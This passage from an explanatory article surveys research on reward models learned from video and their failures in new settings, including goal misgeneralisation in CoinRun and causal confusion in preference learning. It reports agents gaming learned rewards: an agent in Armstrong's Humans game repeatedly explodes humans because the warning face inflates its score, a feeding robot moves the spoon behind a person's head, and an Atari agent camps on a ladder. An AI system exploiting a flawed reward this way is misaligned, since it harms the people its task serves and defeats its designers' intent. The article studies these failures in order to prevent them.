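| Robot and 9 human tasks | 58% | 53% | 55% | 55% |
| Robot and 12 human tasks | 32% | 49% | 57% | 46% |

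With the robot-only reward, the robot closed the drawer 67% of the time but almost never turned the tap. Chen and colleagues suspect that this reward sent the arm to the same part of the table whatever the person's clip showed. If so, the 67% is weak evidence that it had learned to recognise a closed drawer. With nine human tasks, the robot succeeded more than half the time on all three robot tasks. Success fell with twelve human tasks, almost entirely on the drawer, and the reason is unclear.

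The tasks were also not entirely new to DVD, because its frozen video encoder had already learned from all 174 kinds of action in the human collection, including closing things. The tasks did not appear in the robot videos or in the training data for the small network that compares the encoded videos.

The researchers then tested DVD on a real WidowX200 arm. They trained it on robot videos recorded in a scene with a file cabinet, then replaced the cabinet with a toy kitchen for the test. One task, closing the kitchen door, was of a kind seen in training. The other reversed a training task by having the robot push a box left instead of right.

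| Training videos | Close the kitchen door | Push the box left |
|---|---|---|
| None (random actions) | 5/20 | 5/20 |
| Robot only | 5/20 | 6/20 |
| Robot and 6 human tasks | 13/20 | 14/20 |
| Robot and 12 human tasks | 10/20 | 9/20 |

In the new scene, the robot-only reward worked about as well as choosing actions at random. The version with six human tasks did much better, though adding more tasks again did not help. The robot also needed about 75 hours of unsupervised movement, some of it in the test scene, to train its prediction model.

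### Learning what failures have in common

In *Adapt2Reward*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) reused DVD's simulated scenes but added videos of the robot failing. They point out that collections of human video contain few failures. A model trained on these collections can therefore learn to tell closing a drawer from opening it, yet still give a high score to a drawer left half open.

Yang and colleagues tried the obvious remedy of training a classifier on successes and failures, but it gave high rewards to failed attempts at a task it had not trained on. They think that a classifier trained on so little robot data becomes overconfident about the successes it has seen and loses some of what it learned from the human videos.

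Their alternative starts from a pretrained model that turns a video into a vector v and an instruction into a vector t. The reward measures how well the two match. After each pass through the training data, an algorithm sorts the failed videos of each task into three groups by visual similarity. Each group gets its own *failure prompt*, a short sequence of learned numbers that the model attaches to the instruction. The instruction "close the drawer" then has one ordinary version, t, and three failure versions, f₁ to f₃. For a successful video, training increases

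exp(v·t/τ) / (Σⱼ exp(v·tⱼ/τ) + Σₖ exp(v·fₖ/τ)),

where the tⱼ are the instructions in the current batch and τ is a constant. The video has to match its own instruction better than it matches other tasks and better than it matches failed versions of the same task. A failed video has to match the failure version for its own group.

No one has to name the groups. One might contain videos of drawers pushed only halfway, and another might contain videos of arms that missed the handle. The prompts belong to particular training tasks, so any benefit on a new task presumably comes from what the video and text encoders learned during training.

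Yang and colleagues measured transfer to four tasks absent from the robot videos. The methods they compared included LIV, an earlier reward model that matches images with text.

| Reward | Robot only | With 3 human tasks | With 6 | With 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DVD | 19% | 28% | 32% | 40% |
| LIV | 28% | 36% | 39% | 39% |
| Adapt2Reward | 30% | 45% | 69% | 67% |

DVD and LIV learned only from successes, so this table doesn't separate the effect of the failures from that of the model. In a further test that separated the two, removing the failures made transfer to new scenes and tasks worse, and failure prompts helped more than a plain classifier trained on the same failures. Mixing near misses with failures from random movement worked better than using either alone.

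However, learning from failures seems to have helped much only when the training videos were varied. With robot videos only, Adapt2Reward, which learned from failures, had a success rate just two points higher than LIV, which did not. The gap grew to 30 points when both also had videos of humans doing six tasks. As with DVD, the underlying model had already learned from the whole collection of human videos, so the four tasks were new only as robot tasks.

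### A million rollouts and two kinds of label

Robometer, released in March 2026, applies similar ideas to far more data. Liang and colleagues fine-tune a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model with three losses added together:

L = L_progress + L_preference + L_success.

For the progress loss, the target for frame t of a successful video with T frames is t/T. The model assigns probabilities to ten levels of progress, and its estimate is the average of those levels, weighted by probability. For the success loss, it predicts at each frame whether the task is complete. For the preference loss, it receives an instruction and two videos, and predicts which video fulfils the instruction better.

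The preference loss makes failed rollouts usable on a large scale. When a robot drops the cup it was delivering, it is easy to judge that a successful delivery was better, even though it is hard to say what percentage of the failed one was complete. The video pairs for these comparisons come from three sources: attempts of different quality at one task, videos of different tasks, and successful videos paired with partly rewound versions.

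Robometer's reward for a single rollout is its progress estimate, which involves no comparison with another video. The preference loss can therefore affect the reward only through the network shared by the progress and preference outputs. When comparing two videos, this network processes them together, whereas the Bradley–Terry model scores each one separately. Switching to Bradley–Terry reduced Kendall's tau on new scenes from 0.64 to 0.33.

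The training set has 1,059,370 rollouts from 21 kinds of robot, plus videos of people. About 140,000 of the rollouts come from collections that mix successes and failures, and nearly three quarters of those are simulated, so real robot failures are a small part of the data.

For the main test, Liang and colleagues recorded new rollouts at three institutions, in scenes that were not in the training data. The test set covers six embodiments, including human hands, three of which were also absent from the training data. The paper reports 976 rollouts in the test set, though the appendix, which lists only the robot recordings, reports 571.

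The researchers then trained versions of the model without some of its parts:

| Version | Correlation with time (VOC) | Kendall's tau | Gap between successes and failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress loss only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| With preferences | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| With preferences and failed rollouts | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| Full data, but no pretrained vision-language model | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

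The first three versions have almost the same VOC, but Kendall's tau for ranking attempts rises from 0.31 in the first to 0.64 in the third. If there were no ties, the first would order about 66% of pairs correctly and the third 82%. The largest single improvement came from adding comparisons that included no failed rollouts, which helps laboratories that have few of them. The smaller network in the last row ranks attempts at chance level in the new setting, even after training on a million rollouts. It also used a different architecture, so pretraining may not account for the whole difference.

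VOC was more informative on a two-armed Trossen robot, which the training data did not include. With the progress loss alone it was only 0.20, meaning the model could barely track progress through a successful attempt. Adding preferences raised it to 0.90.

Another ablation removed one source of pairs at a time from the full model. Leaving out the rewound videos reduced tau from 0.64 to 0.48, and leaving out pairs of different quality reduced it to 0.59. The rewound videos, which are edited successes, therefore helped the model rank real attempts in new scenes, and in this test they mattered more than the failures.

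Robometer was much better at recognising the task than at judging how well the robot did it. Given two videos from the new scenes, it picked the one that matched the instruction 97.6% of the time. When both videos showed the same task done at different levels of quality, it picked the better one 82.5% of the time, so a reward model that recognises the task in a new scene can still fail to detect a mistake such as a toppled bowl.

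The progress estimate also depends on how the instruction is worded. On a coffee-making task with several steps, the estimate stalled or fell when the instruction was brief, and rose steadily when the instruction described the steps in detail.

Robometer did less well on RoboFAC, a set of successes and failures recorded by other people, where its tau was 0.44. Some fine-tuning on RoboFAC raised this to 0.80. The same fine-tuning of the original vision-language model, without Robometer's training, reached only 0.10. So the broad training gave Robometer a good starting point for a new setting, even though its first scores there were mediocre.

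### Practising with the transferred reward

Liang and colleagues also used Robometer to train real robots. In the first experiment, a Franka arm had to take a bowl out of a tall dish rack and put it on a cluttered table. The arm started with a pretrained policy, π₀, that succeeded 20% of the time. Reinforcement learning trained a smaller network to steer π₀, which stayed frozen. After about 40 minutes of practice, the success rate was 85% with rewards from Robometer and 55% with rewards from RoboReward.

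The reward model also detected when an attempt had succeeded. Each step earned the predicted progress minus 1, which is never positive, until the model detected success and the episode ended with a positive reward. A false detection could therefore teach the robot to repeat a mistake. RoboReward produced 45 false detections, often because the robot had moved the wrong object, and only 6 correct ones. Robometer produced 18 correct detections and no false ones. Surprisingly, RoboReward still improved the policy.

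In a longer task, the robot had to put corn in a pot and then put on the lid. Training with Robometer raised the success rate from 20% to 70%, while training with RoboReward left it at 20%. The original policy tended to drop the corn near the pot, and RoboReward often gave this the top score, which let the robot move on to the lid. After training with RoboReward, the policy dropped corn in various parts of the dish rack.

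Both tasks used a familiar type of robot in a new scene. Robometer's training data included many videos from DROID, a dataset recorded with the same type of arm and a similar camera set-up. A stricter test used an SO-101 arm, which was not in the training data. The researchers trained policies for two tasks on stored successes and failures, without further practice. Success rates with Robometer's reward were on average 2.4 times as high as with the best alternative reward. All these results come from 20 trials per condition.

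Robometer can also flag failures while a robot works. The researchers looked for a stretch of frames in which predicted progress falls clearly over time, and also checked whether the model reported success. They tested this on 100 attempts at seven tasks in new scenes:

| Model | Failures caught | Successes passed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 20% | 100% | 0.33 |
| RoboReward-4B | 69% | 63% | 0.74 |
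| Robometer | 77% | 70% | 0.81 |

Robometer missed almost a quarter of the failures and raised a false alarm on three in ten successes. Its results varied by task. At stirring a pot, it caught 82% of failures and passed every success. At folding a towel, it caught close to 55% of failures and passed a similar share of successes, which is little better than chance. Liang and colleagues add that they did not train Robometer to recognise dangerous states, and that it cannot detect problems such as an unstable grip until they become visible.

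### Predicting what success should look like

Another approach is to generate an image of the finished task for each new scene. *RoboScape-R* (Tang, Shang and colleagues, 2025) trains a world model that takes the first camera image and an instruction, and generates a video of the task being done. The reward measures how closely the current image resembles the last frame of that video, with a bonus when a second world model predicts that the task is finished.

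They compared four rewards on a successful pick-and-place attempt in a simulated scene that was not in the training data:

| Reward | How it works | In the new scene |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | Handwritten, using the simulator's state | Works well |
| World model | Similarity to the generated goal, plus the bonus | Works well |
| Embedding-based | An output added to a world model and fitted to handwritten rewards | Works less well |
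| Proxy-based | A separate small network that scores images | Works worst |

A new object doesn't affect the handwritten rule, because the rule uses coordinates rather than the image. Tang and colleagues attribute the world-model reward's success to the large amount of video used to build it. But the comparison shows only one attempt, which succeeded, so it is much weaker evidence than Robometer's rankings.

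They also trained policies and tested them in new scenes. Averaged over two types of policy and four tasks, success was 37.5 points higher after training in the world model than after training in the simulator with the handwritten reward. That gain can't be credited to the reward alone, because the policies practised in many scenes in the world model but only one in the simulator.

A policy may not transfer to new scenes even when the reward it was trained on does. In the simulator, the handwritten reward was as correct in new scenes as in the familiar one, but the larger policy's success rate at picking and placing fell from 92.5% in the familiar scene to 54.5% in new ones. To benefit from a transferable reward, the robot has to practise in the new setting or in enough other settings.

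XIPER also relies on prediction, but it asks whether the agent's movement looks like an expert's. Yang, Zu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Cross-domain Videos with Video Prediction Model*, train a network p on expert videos to predict each frame from the 16 before it. A second network, T, redraws the agent's images to look like the expert's. The reward for the frame o_t is

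r_t = log p(T(o_t) | T(o_{t−16}), …, T(o_{t−1})),

plus a bonus for exploration. If the agent moves as the expert would, the next frame is easy to predict and the reward is high. There are no undesired videos, so the reward can penalise a behaviour only for being unlike the expert's.

Yang and colleagues tested XIPER on simulated bodies that differed from the expert's. In eight tasks the expert was orange and the agent grey, and in three the agent had a thicker body, which also changed how it moved. XIPER achieved higher returns than the other methods on most tasks. An older version without the redrawing step did reasonably well with the new colour, but its performance dropped sharply with the new body.

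This kind of transfer first requires training the redrawing network on 50 episodes of random movement per task in the new setting. For walking and running, a network that produced somewhat worse images did as well as the best one or better. But for balancing a pole, a modest loss of image quality made training fail completely, probably because a few misplaced pixels can hide the pole's angle.

On a real robot arm, XIPER's reward correlated well with the true reward, although its expert videos came only from a simulator. The researchers did not train the arm with this reward, so the result doesn't show whether the reward would stay accurate if a robot were trained to maximise it.

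### Which kinds of change have the tests covered?

The evidence that the reward carries over is strongest for changes in appearance. DVD was tested in scenes with changed colours and viewpoint, and XIPER's predecessor tolerated a new colour without adaptation. Adapt2Reward learned from a single fixed camera. When the camera was moved, its results on four tasks ranged from a 5-point gain in success to a 12-point loss, while Concept2Robot lost up to 37 points.

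Extra objects hurt performance more than a moved camera did. With distracting objects, Adapt2Reward lost 20 points at pushing a box from left to right and 32 at pushing one onto a book, although two other tasks were unaffected. Concept2Robot lost between 19 and 54 points. This may be because a new camera angle changes the whole image consistently, whereas an extra object can be mistaken for the target.

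Results for a *change in dynamics or body* are mixed, but better than one might expect. Robometer's tau was 0.87 on the SO-101 arm and 0.57 on the Trossen robot, neither of which was in its training data. On two sets of recordings from the Franka arm, which was in the training data, it was 0.63 and 0.57. The SO-101 did simple pick-and-place tasks while the Trossen had to unzip a pencil case, so task difficulty may have mattered more than whether the robot was new.

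These tests change both how the robot looks and how it moves. None of them changes only the physics while keeping the image the same, as a full cup or a slippery shelf would. In theory, the reward may fail to carry over in that case. DVD's experiments would not have revealed such a failure, because the researchers gave the planner a new dynamics model for every scene.

A *changed correlation* has received the least attention. No experiment here was designed to separate features that occurred together in the training videos, but the dish-rack task did so by accident. In most demonstrations, a robot that picks something up and puts it down has moved the right object. In the dish-rack scene, the table was cluttered and the pretrained policy often moved the wrong object. RoboReward still gave it the maximum reward, even though RoboReward's training had included videos with changed instructions.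 Robometer did not make this mistake in that scene. Its training also included mismatched videos, half of them paired with a video from the same dataset so that the model could not use the background to tell the tasks apart.

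## What does the reward track when good and bad videos differ in several ways?

The dish-rack task happened to separate correlated features. Other researchers separate them deliberately, mostly in games and simulators, where they can control which features occur together during training.

### The coin at the right-hand end

CoinRun is a platform game in which an agent starts at the left of each level and must get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then tested them on levels where it could be anywhere. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. The researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning an agent keeps its skills in a new environment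 but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

The game already generated a new layout for every level, but the agents went for the coin much more often when the researchers also placed it at random in 2% of the training levels. Higher percentages helped further. Moving the goal only slightly was less effective. In a maze where the agent had to find cheese, the researchers gradually enlarged the area in the top right corner where the cheese could be. The agents kept relying on its usual location until that area was quite large.

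When two features fit the training data equally well, the network relies on the one it learns more easily. Agents that learned to reach a yellow line in a maze later had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. They chose the gem 89% of the time, although nothing in their training indicated whether colour or shape mattered.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes training an agent to minimise its largest regret instead of maximising its average reward. *Regret* is the gap between the best possible reward in a level and the reward the agent gets. If the coin lies away from the right-hand end in 2% of levels, an agent that never collects it there loses only 2% of the average reward, so maximising the average gives it little incentive to change. An agent trained to minimise its largest regret has to account for those levels, because it loses all of the available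 reward in them if it misses the coin. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation can survive when an agent approximately maximises average reward, but not when it approximately minimises its largest regret. In grid-world experiments, regret-based training was also more robust, though it did not always find the ideal policy.

In all these experiments the reward was correct, and the policy learned the wrong thing from it. When the reward is learned from video, the same confusion can arise earlier, in the reward itself. Suppose someone trains a classifier on CoinRun, using clips that end at the coin as desired videos and clips in which the agent dies on the way as undesired ones. Each clip then gets the same score from a reward for touching the coin as from a reward for reaching the right-hand wall, much like with the lever and tray rewards. If the classifier learns to reward reaching the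 wall, even a perfectly trained policy will run past the coin. Minimising regret doesn't help, because a policy that runs to the wall has no regret under that reward.

### A game with a yellow score bar

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, built a small game called Humans that shows how a mistaken reward model leads to reward hacking. In the game, people fleeing danger enter the screen from the left, and the player has to get them off the right side. Obstacles block their way, and they soon die if they can't get out.

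The player has two commands. Pressing "d" makes the human furthest to the right drill through the obstacle in front. Pressing "e" makes that human explode, which clears some obstacles but kills the human and anyone nearby. A large yellow frowning face then appears to signal a mistake. The true reward is the number of humans saved, and a yellow bar at the top of the screen grows with each rescue. Careful drilling is the best strategy, but pressing "d" constantly is almost as good.

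To train the reward model, a person recorded several playthroughs in which they drilled efficiently and got the humans out in time. Each rescue was labelled. A network learned to recognise the increase in reward from the ten frames before a rescue and the ten after it. Its accuracy on held-out recordings was close to perfect.

Armstrong then tested the network on edited images. It rarely reported a reward when a human left the screen but the bar stayed the same, and did so far more often when the bar grew but nobody had left. This makes no difference in ordinary play, where the two events always happen together. But the frowning face covers the score bar with yellow, and the network gave it a higher score than a real rescue. Armstrong trained the reward model several times, and the face got a high score in every run, as did the explosion itself in some of them.

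An agent trained on this reward soon learned to press "e" repeatedly and blow up one human after another, because the warning meant to discourage explosions increased its reward. The playthroughs showed only good play, so the network could not learn from them that a frowning face was bad.

### Correcting the reward from the agent's own behaviour

Armstrong's learning system then tries to correct the original learned reward, R_p, without further human help. The corrected reward is called R_c.

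1. **Compare.** The system collects the images that score highest in the agent's play and the high-reward images from the recordings. It divides each set into levels 0–9 and levels 10–19, which gives four groups of about 400 images. A classifier learned to separate the agent's images from the recorded ones in its first pass through the data, but took longer to separate the two ranges of levels. The agent's high-scoring images therefore differed from the recordings by more than one set of levels differs from another.
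2. **Relabel and retrain.** The system adds the agent's high-scoring images to the original training data as examples of low reward, and trains R_c on the result.
3. **Check.** A new agent trained on R_c presses "d" all the time. Its high-scoring images are hard to tell apart from the recorded ones, so the system has no reason to suspect another hack.
4. **Act cautiously.** The system doesn't know which reward is correct, so it trains a policy on a combination of the two.

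Armstrong tried several combinations:

| Reward used for the final policy | Result |
|---|---|
| R_c alone | Saves the humans in almost every case |
| The lower of R_p and R_c, at each moment or over the whole episode | Saves the humans in almost every case |
| A weighted sum in which R_c counts double | Almost as good |
| A sum with equal weights | In between, and very variable |
| A weighted sum in which R_p counts double | Disastrous |

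Before adding the two rewards, Armstrong put them on a common scale. Suppose the best possible total on each is 1. Blowing everyone up gets about 1 from R_p and 0 from R_c, while saving everyone gets about 1 from R_c and a little from R_p, because the bar grows. With equal weights, the two strategies earn similar amounts, so small differences during training can determine which one the agent learns. Using the lower of the two rewards instead of their sum avoids this, because explosions get nothing from R_c.

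Relabelling resembles the earlier methods that add the agent's own states as negative examples, but it adds only images that scored highly and looked unfamiliar. This is still risky because, as Armstrong acknowledges, an unfamiliar way of getting a high score may be a real improvement. For example, relabelling would probably have labelled the agent's trick in Q\*bert as a mistake.

The system could instead stop after the comparison, show a person both sets of images and ask whether both deserve a high reward. *Value generalisation 2 the missing hole in AIs abilities* argues that recognising an unfamiliar situation is valuable even if the AI only pauses or asks for help. Standard classifiers don't recognise unfamiliar situations. In the paper's example, a classifier meant to tell wolves from huskies learns to detect snow in the background, and applies the same rule to every new image without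 any sign that something is wrong.

### Why the added negatives did not teach the concept

R_c led to good behaviour, but that doesn't mean the network had learned to recognise a rescue. One reader reran the experiment with Armstrong's code and tested both reward models on edited images:

| Edited image | Response of R_p | Response of R_c |
|---|---|---|
| The bar grows, but nobody is saved | 0.578 | 0.597 |
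| A human is saved, but the bar stays frozen | Near 0 | Near 0 |

Adding negatives had hardly changed either response. The reader got similar results with every number of negatives tried, up to Armstrong's 720. The corrected model no longer rewarded explosions, but it still relied on the bar to recognise a rescue.

To see why, consider four simple rules that the network might learn:

| Image | Reward rescues | Reward bar growth | Require both | Accept either |
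|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue, bar grows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| No rescue, bar unchanged | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rescue, bar frozen | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| No rescue, bar grows | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The recorded playthroughs contain only the first two kinds of image, and all four rules score them correctly. Letting the agent play adds images of frowning faces, but the network can learn to reject a large yellow shape and still reward the ordinary growth of the bar. The game never produces a rescue with a frozen bar, so no rollout can show that such a rescue deserves a reward. The commenter concludes that negatives from rollouts can remove a hack but can't teach the network the concept.

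Adding a negative example in which the bar grows without a rescue would rule out a network that rewards bar growth alone, and one that accepts either bar growth or a rescue. A network that requires both would still fit the data.

The reader therefore tried *counterfactual positives*, edited images that show a good outcome without a feature that normally comes with it. These images showed rescues with the bar frozen and were labelled as high reward. As few as 40 began to shift the model. Its response to a rescue with a frozen bar rose above zero, and in the reported comparison its response to the bar alone fell from 0.516 to 0.191. These tests used levels the model had not seen in training.

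The fall is larger than the training labels require. The edited rescues rule out a network that rewards only bar growth and one that requires both features, but a network that accepts either feature would still fit, because no image of the bar growing alone had a negative label. A likely explanation is that once the network has to recognise rescues with a frozen bar, it can use the same features for ordinary rescues, so training no longer gives much weight to the bar.

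This is one small experiment on a very simple game, reported in a forum comment. Before the edited positives were added, the model's response to the bar was 0.516 in one comparison and 0.578 in the other, so results seem to vary between runs or set-ups, though by much less than the reported fall. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with videos of real robots.

The argument about missing combinations applies to real videos. If the arm draws back after every successful delivery, a reward model may give reward only when the cup is on the shelf and the arm is drawn back. Adding videos in which the arm draws back while still holding the cup would stop the model from rewarding the arm's position alone. To show that the position doesn't matter, people would also have to film some good deliveries that end with the arm still extended, or edit existing videos to end that way. Changing the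 instruction on existing videos can't do this, because it leaves the arm and the cup as they were.

A reward function that requires an irrelevant feature produces false negatives, which often do less harm than the false positives that come from rewarding that feature on its own. But the requirement can prevent transfer altogether. In a version of Humans without a score bar, the corrected reward function would give an agent almost no reward for saving people, so the agent would have little to learn from.

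Freezing the bar was also easy because Armstrong's code draws it. In a kitchen video, an editor would first have to suspect that the arm was the problem, and then change it without leaving traces that the network could use as a new shortcut.

### Accurate on held-out data, wrong in use

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found the same kind of error in simulated robot tasks. In Reacher, an arm moves its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoon of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm. The researchers used each task's true reward to decide which of two rollouts was better. They trained reward models on 52,326 such comparisons, then trained policies on the learned rewards.

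| Task | Held-out pairs ranked correctly | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

Reinforcement learning optimised the learned reward, so poor optimisation does not explain why the policies failed. In Feeding, the learned reward averaged 277 for the policy trained on it but only 124 for the better policy, which was trained on the true reward.

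The errors came from correlations in the training rollouts. In Feeding, most rollouts brought the spoon towards the mouth from the front, and the reward model learned to use the signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth instead of the distance between them. The two measures agree while the spoon is in front of the face, but the signed difference keeps improving after the spoon has passed the mouth, so the robot learned to move the spoon towards the back of the person's head. In Reacher, states with a high reward tended to have slightly higher joint speeds, and the trained arm folded up and spun very fast. A weak correlation was enough to cause this because the agent could reach speeds far beyond those in the training data.

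Tien and colleagues then varied the reward model's inputs. In Reacher, joint angles and speeds have no effect on the true reward, and performance improved almost steadily as the researchers removed these *distractor features*. In Feeding, removing distractors did not help, because the misleading feature was the position of the spoon relative to the mouth, which the reward depends on. These models all took lists of numbers as input. Video contains many more irrelevant features, and people can't delete them from a list, though Kim and colleagues did something similar when they showed their classifier a plain floor.

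Leaving out relevant information can be just as harmful. In another test on Feeding, Tien and colleagues hid the position of the food from the learner:

| What the learner had | Success |
|---|---|
| Learned reward, food position included | 97.3% |
| Learned reward, food position hidden | 4.0% |
| True reward, food position hidden from the policy | 99.0% |

The first figure is well above the 60% in the previous table, so the two tests must have used different settings. The policy could feed the person well without observing the food. But without food information, the reward model had to fit the preferences using the spoon's position and irrelevant joint movements, and the robot brought the spoon to the mouth while spilling the food. If the camera is placed so that the arm hides the bowl in many training videos, the reward model may learn to distinguish good deliveries from bad ones by something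 else in view.

The researchers also made the preferences less reliable in four ways:

- choosing the better rollout only with a certain probability, which was higher for clearer differences;
- giving earlier moments less weight;
- skipping pairs in which both rollouts were poor;
- reversing 10% of the labels at random.

Accuracy on held-out pairs remained high, but the policies became much worse. One reward model with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse behaviour than another with 98.5% accuracy and less training data. More data and larger networks did not reliably solve the problem.

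The EPIC distance measures how far a learned reward is from the true one. Rewards learned from noisy preferences were closer to the true reward than those learned from perfect preferences when measured on the states used to train the reward model, but further from it when measured on the states that agents reached during reinforcement learning. Testing only on more videos like the training set can therefore make the worse reward look better.

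Tien and colleagues tried adding a penalty for straying from the training data, but performance got even worse. A separate network computed the penalty, and the agent exploited that network's errors as well. Giving the reward model a more useful feature worked better. In Itch Scratching, the reward depends on a combination of contact, movement and force. The model did not learn this combination from the individual measurements, even with more data and no distractors. Adding a single feature that recorded whether the robot had made a proper scratching movement improved performance dramatically.

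### When a step towards the goal becomes the goal

A feature can be necessary for success and still be the wrong thing to reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) discusses a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues in which agents played Atari games with learned rewards. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to use a ladder on the way to a key. The learned reward was high at the top of the ladder because that position usually came before success. The agent stayed there indefinitely because it could keep collecting this reward, whereas finishing the level would have ended the game.

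Langosco and colleagues found a similar confusion in agents trained on a correct reward. The agents needed keys to open chests and got a reward only for opening a chest. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agents often collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests.

Reward models that learn from the order of frames can have the same problem, because they learn to give high scores to whatever comes shortly before success. Holding a cup just above the shelf might score 0.8 at every step. Rewarding only the change in the score, as Biza and colleagues do, removes the benefit of waiting. With a discount factor of 0.99, each step spent at 0.8 would then give a reward of 0.99 · 0.8 − 0.8 = −0.008. But holding the cup there could still earn a reward if the separate success detector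 has learned to accept a cup that is merely close to the shelf.

### Finding two explanations and asking which is right

If the labelled data fit several rewards, a system could try to find more than one and ask a person to choose. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023), a paper named after the game, tests this with an agent called ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation). The AXRP podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) describes concept extrapolation as extending a concept sensibly to new situations. For example, a system that recognises hot dogs would have to decide what to do with a new combination of sausage and bread.

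ACE first learns from CoinRun levels in which the coin is at the right-hand end and the agent gets a reward for reaching it. The agent then explores 50 levels without rewards, where the coin is in random places, moving mostly to the right and storing the images from the first 50 steps of each level. ACE uses the labelled and unlabelled images to produce two possible rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin.

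The algorithm is proprietary, so the paper doesn't explain exactly how it finds these two rewards. The researchers say it uses *diversification*, and they describe a published method of this kind called DivDis. DivDis trains one network with several outputs, which must all fit the labelled data. On unlabelled data, it also penalises the *mutual information* between the outputs' predictions, a measure of how well one output predicts another. In CoinRun, this would push one output towards the coin and the other towards the right-hand end, because the two can differ only in the new levels.

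The researchers then train two versions of the agent. A cautious version maximises the average of the two rewards. In the other version, a person looks at one high-scoring image for each reward and picks the correct one, which takes a single bit of feedback. That agent then practises in the new levels for 100,000 steps, using the chosen reward. The researchers tested the agents on 50,000 different levels:

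| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves or jumps to the right at random | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, average of both rewards | 65.42% |
| ACE, after one human choice | 71.70% |

The first row shows that an agent that ignores the coin still runs into it more than half the time. The standard agent beat that rate by only 3.63 points, perhaps just because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. After the human choice, ACE did 16.20 points better. In one level it also turned back to get a coin it had passed, while the standard agent kept jumping against the wall.

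The agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels, though Armstrong and colleagues present the result as solving the CoinRun challenge. They give no score for an agent trained on the true reward with the coin in random places, so we can't tell how many of these failures came from a lack of skill. ACE also practised in the new levels, while the standard agent did not, which could explain part of ACE's advantage.

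The method needs unlabelled data in which the confused features don't always occur together. If the coin had been at the right-hand end in all 50 new levels, the algorithm could not have used the images to distinguish the two goals. The correct reward must also be one of the two candidates. In a kitchen, the good and bad videos may differ in the arm's position, the lighting, the speed of movement and the state of the bowl, so both candidates could easily be wrong.

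Within those limits, the approach would suit video rewards well, because unlabelled rollouts from a new kitchen are much easier to collect than labelled ones, and a person can quickly judge whether an image shows a good delivery.

### Choosing which rollouts people compare

Often a spurious feature correlates strongly but not perfectly with good behaviour, and the training data already contain a few informative exceptions. In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) look for these exceptions by choosing which rollouts to ask a person about. They use the term *reward confusion* for a learned reward that depends on a spurious feature.

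Confusing Minigrid is a set of six tasks in a simple grid world, designed to test this. In three tasks, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves and calms when it stops. Agents that go straight to the goal and stop there end up with calm water, so a reward model may learn to reward calm water, which an agent can get by standing still anywhere. In the other three, the goal has a typical position or colour in 90% of the training environments. For example, the key that the agent has to pick up is usually yellow during training but can be any colour in the test.

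The IMPEC method builds up a ranked list of rollouts. Its reward model is a *Bayesian neural network*, which keeps a range of plausible values for each weight instead of a single value. IMPEC selects the rollout whose place in the ranking would reduce this uncertainty the most. If some plausible versions of the network reward calm water and others reward reaching the goal, they would disagree about an agent that stops halfway, so that rollout is a good one to ask about.

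A person then compares the new rollout with a few others until the method can place it in the list. Its position also gives its order relative to every other rollout in the list, so ranking 20 rollouts of different quality yields 190 ordered pairs, although the person judges far fewer.

The researchers trained a policy on each learned reward and measured its average true return over five runs:

| Task | Standard preference learning | IMPEC |
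|---|---|---|
| Empty room, with water | 12.90 | 18.13 |
| Moving obstacles, with water | 7.17 | 11.78 |
| Lava, with water | 8.70 | 17.65 |
| Lava, goal usually in one place | 3.51 | 7.21 |
| Fetch a key, usually yellow | 10.60 | 11.52 |
| Go to a door, usually in the upper wall | 1.58 | 1.67 |

The improvement was large in the first four tasks and small in the last two. No method did well on the door task. On the lava task with water, the standard method's returns had a standard deviation of 12.83, compared with 1.97 for IMPEC. The methods differed mainly in how often a run ended up with the wrong goal. Each task had only five runs, and Chen, Toyer and Shkurti describe the statistical evidence as not particularly strong. Two other methods chose their questions more carefully than the standard one but often did no better, so asking about uncertain cases doesn't reliably prevent reward confusion.

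IMPEC may also be sensitive to mistakes in the preferences, because one wrong answer can put a rollout in the wrong place and produce several wrong pairs. The experiments used relatively little noise. IMPEC can also only choose among rollouts that already exist. In the Humans game, every rescue makes the bar grow, so IMPEC would find no exception however many comparisons a person made.
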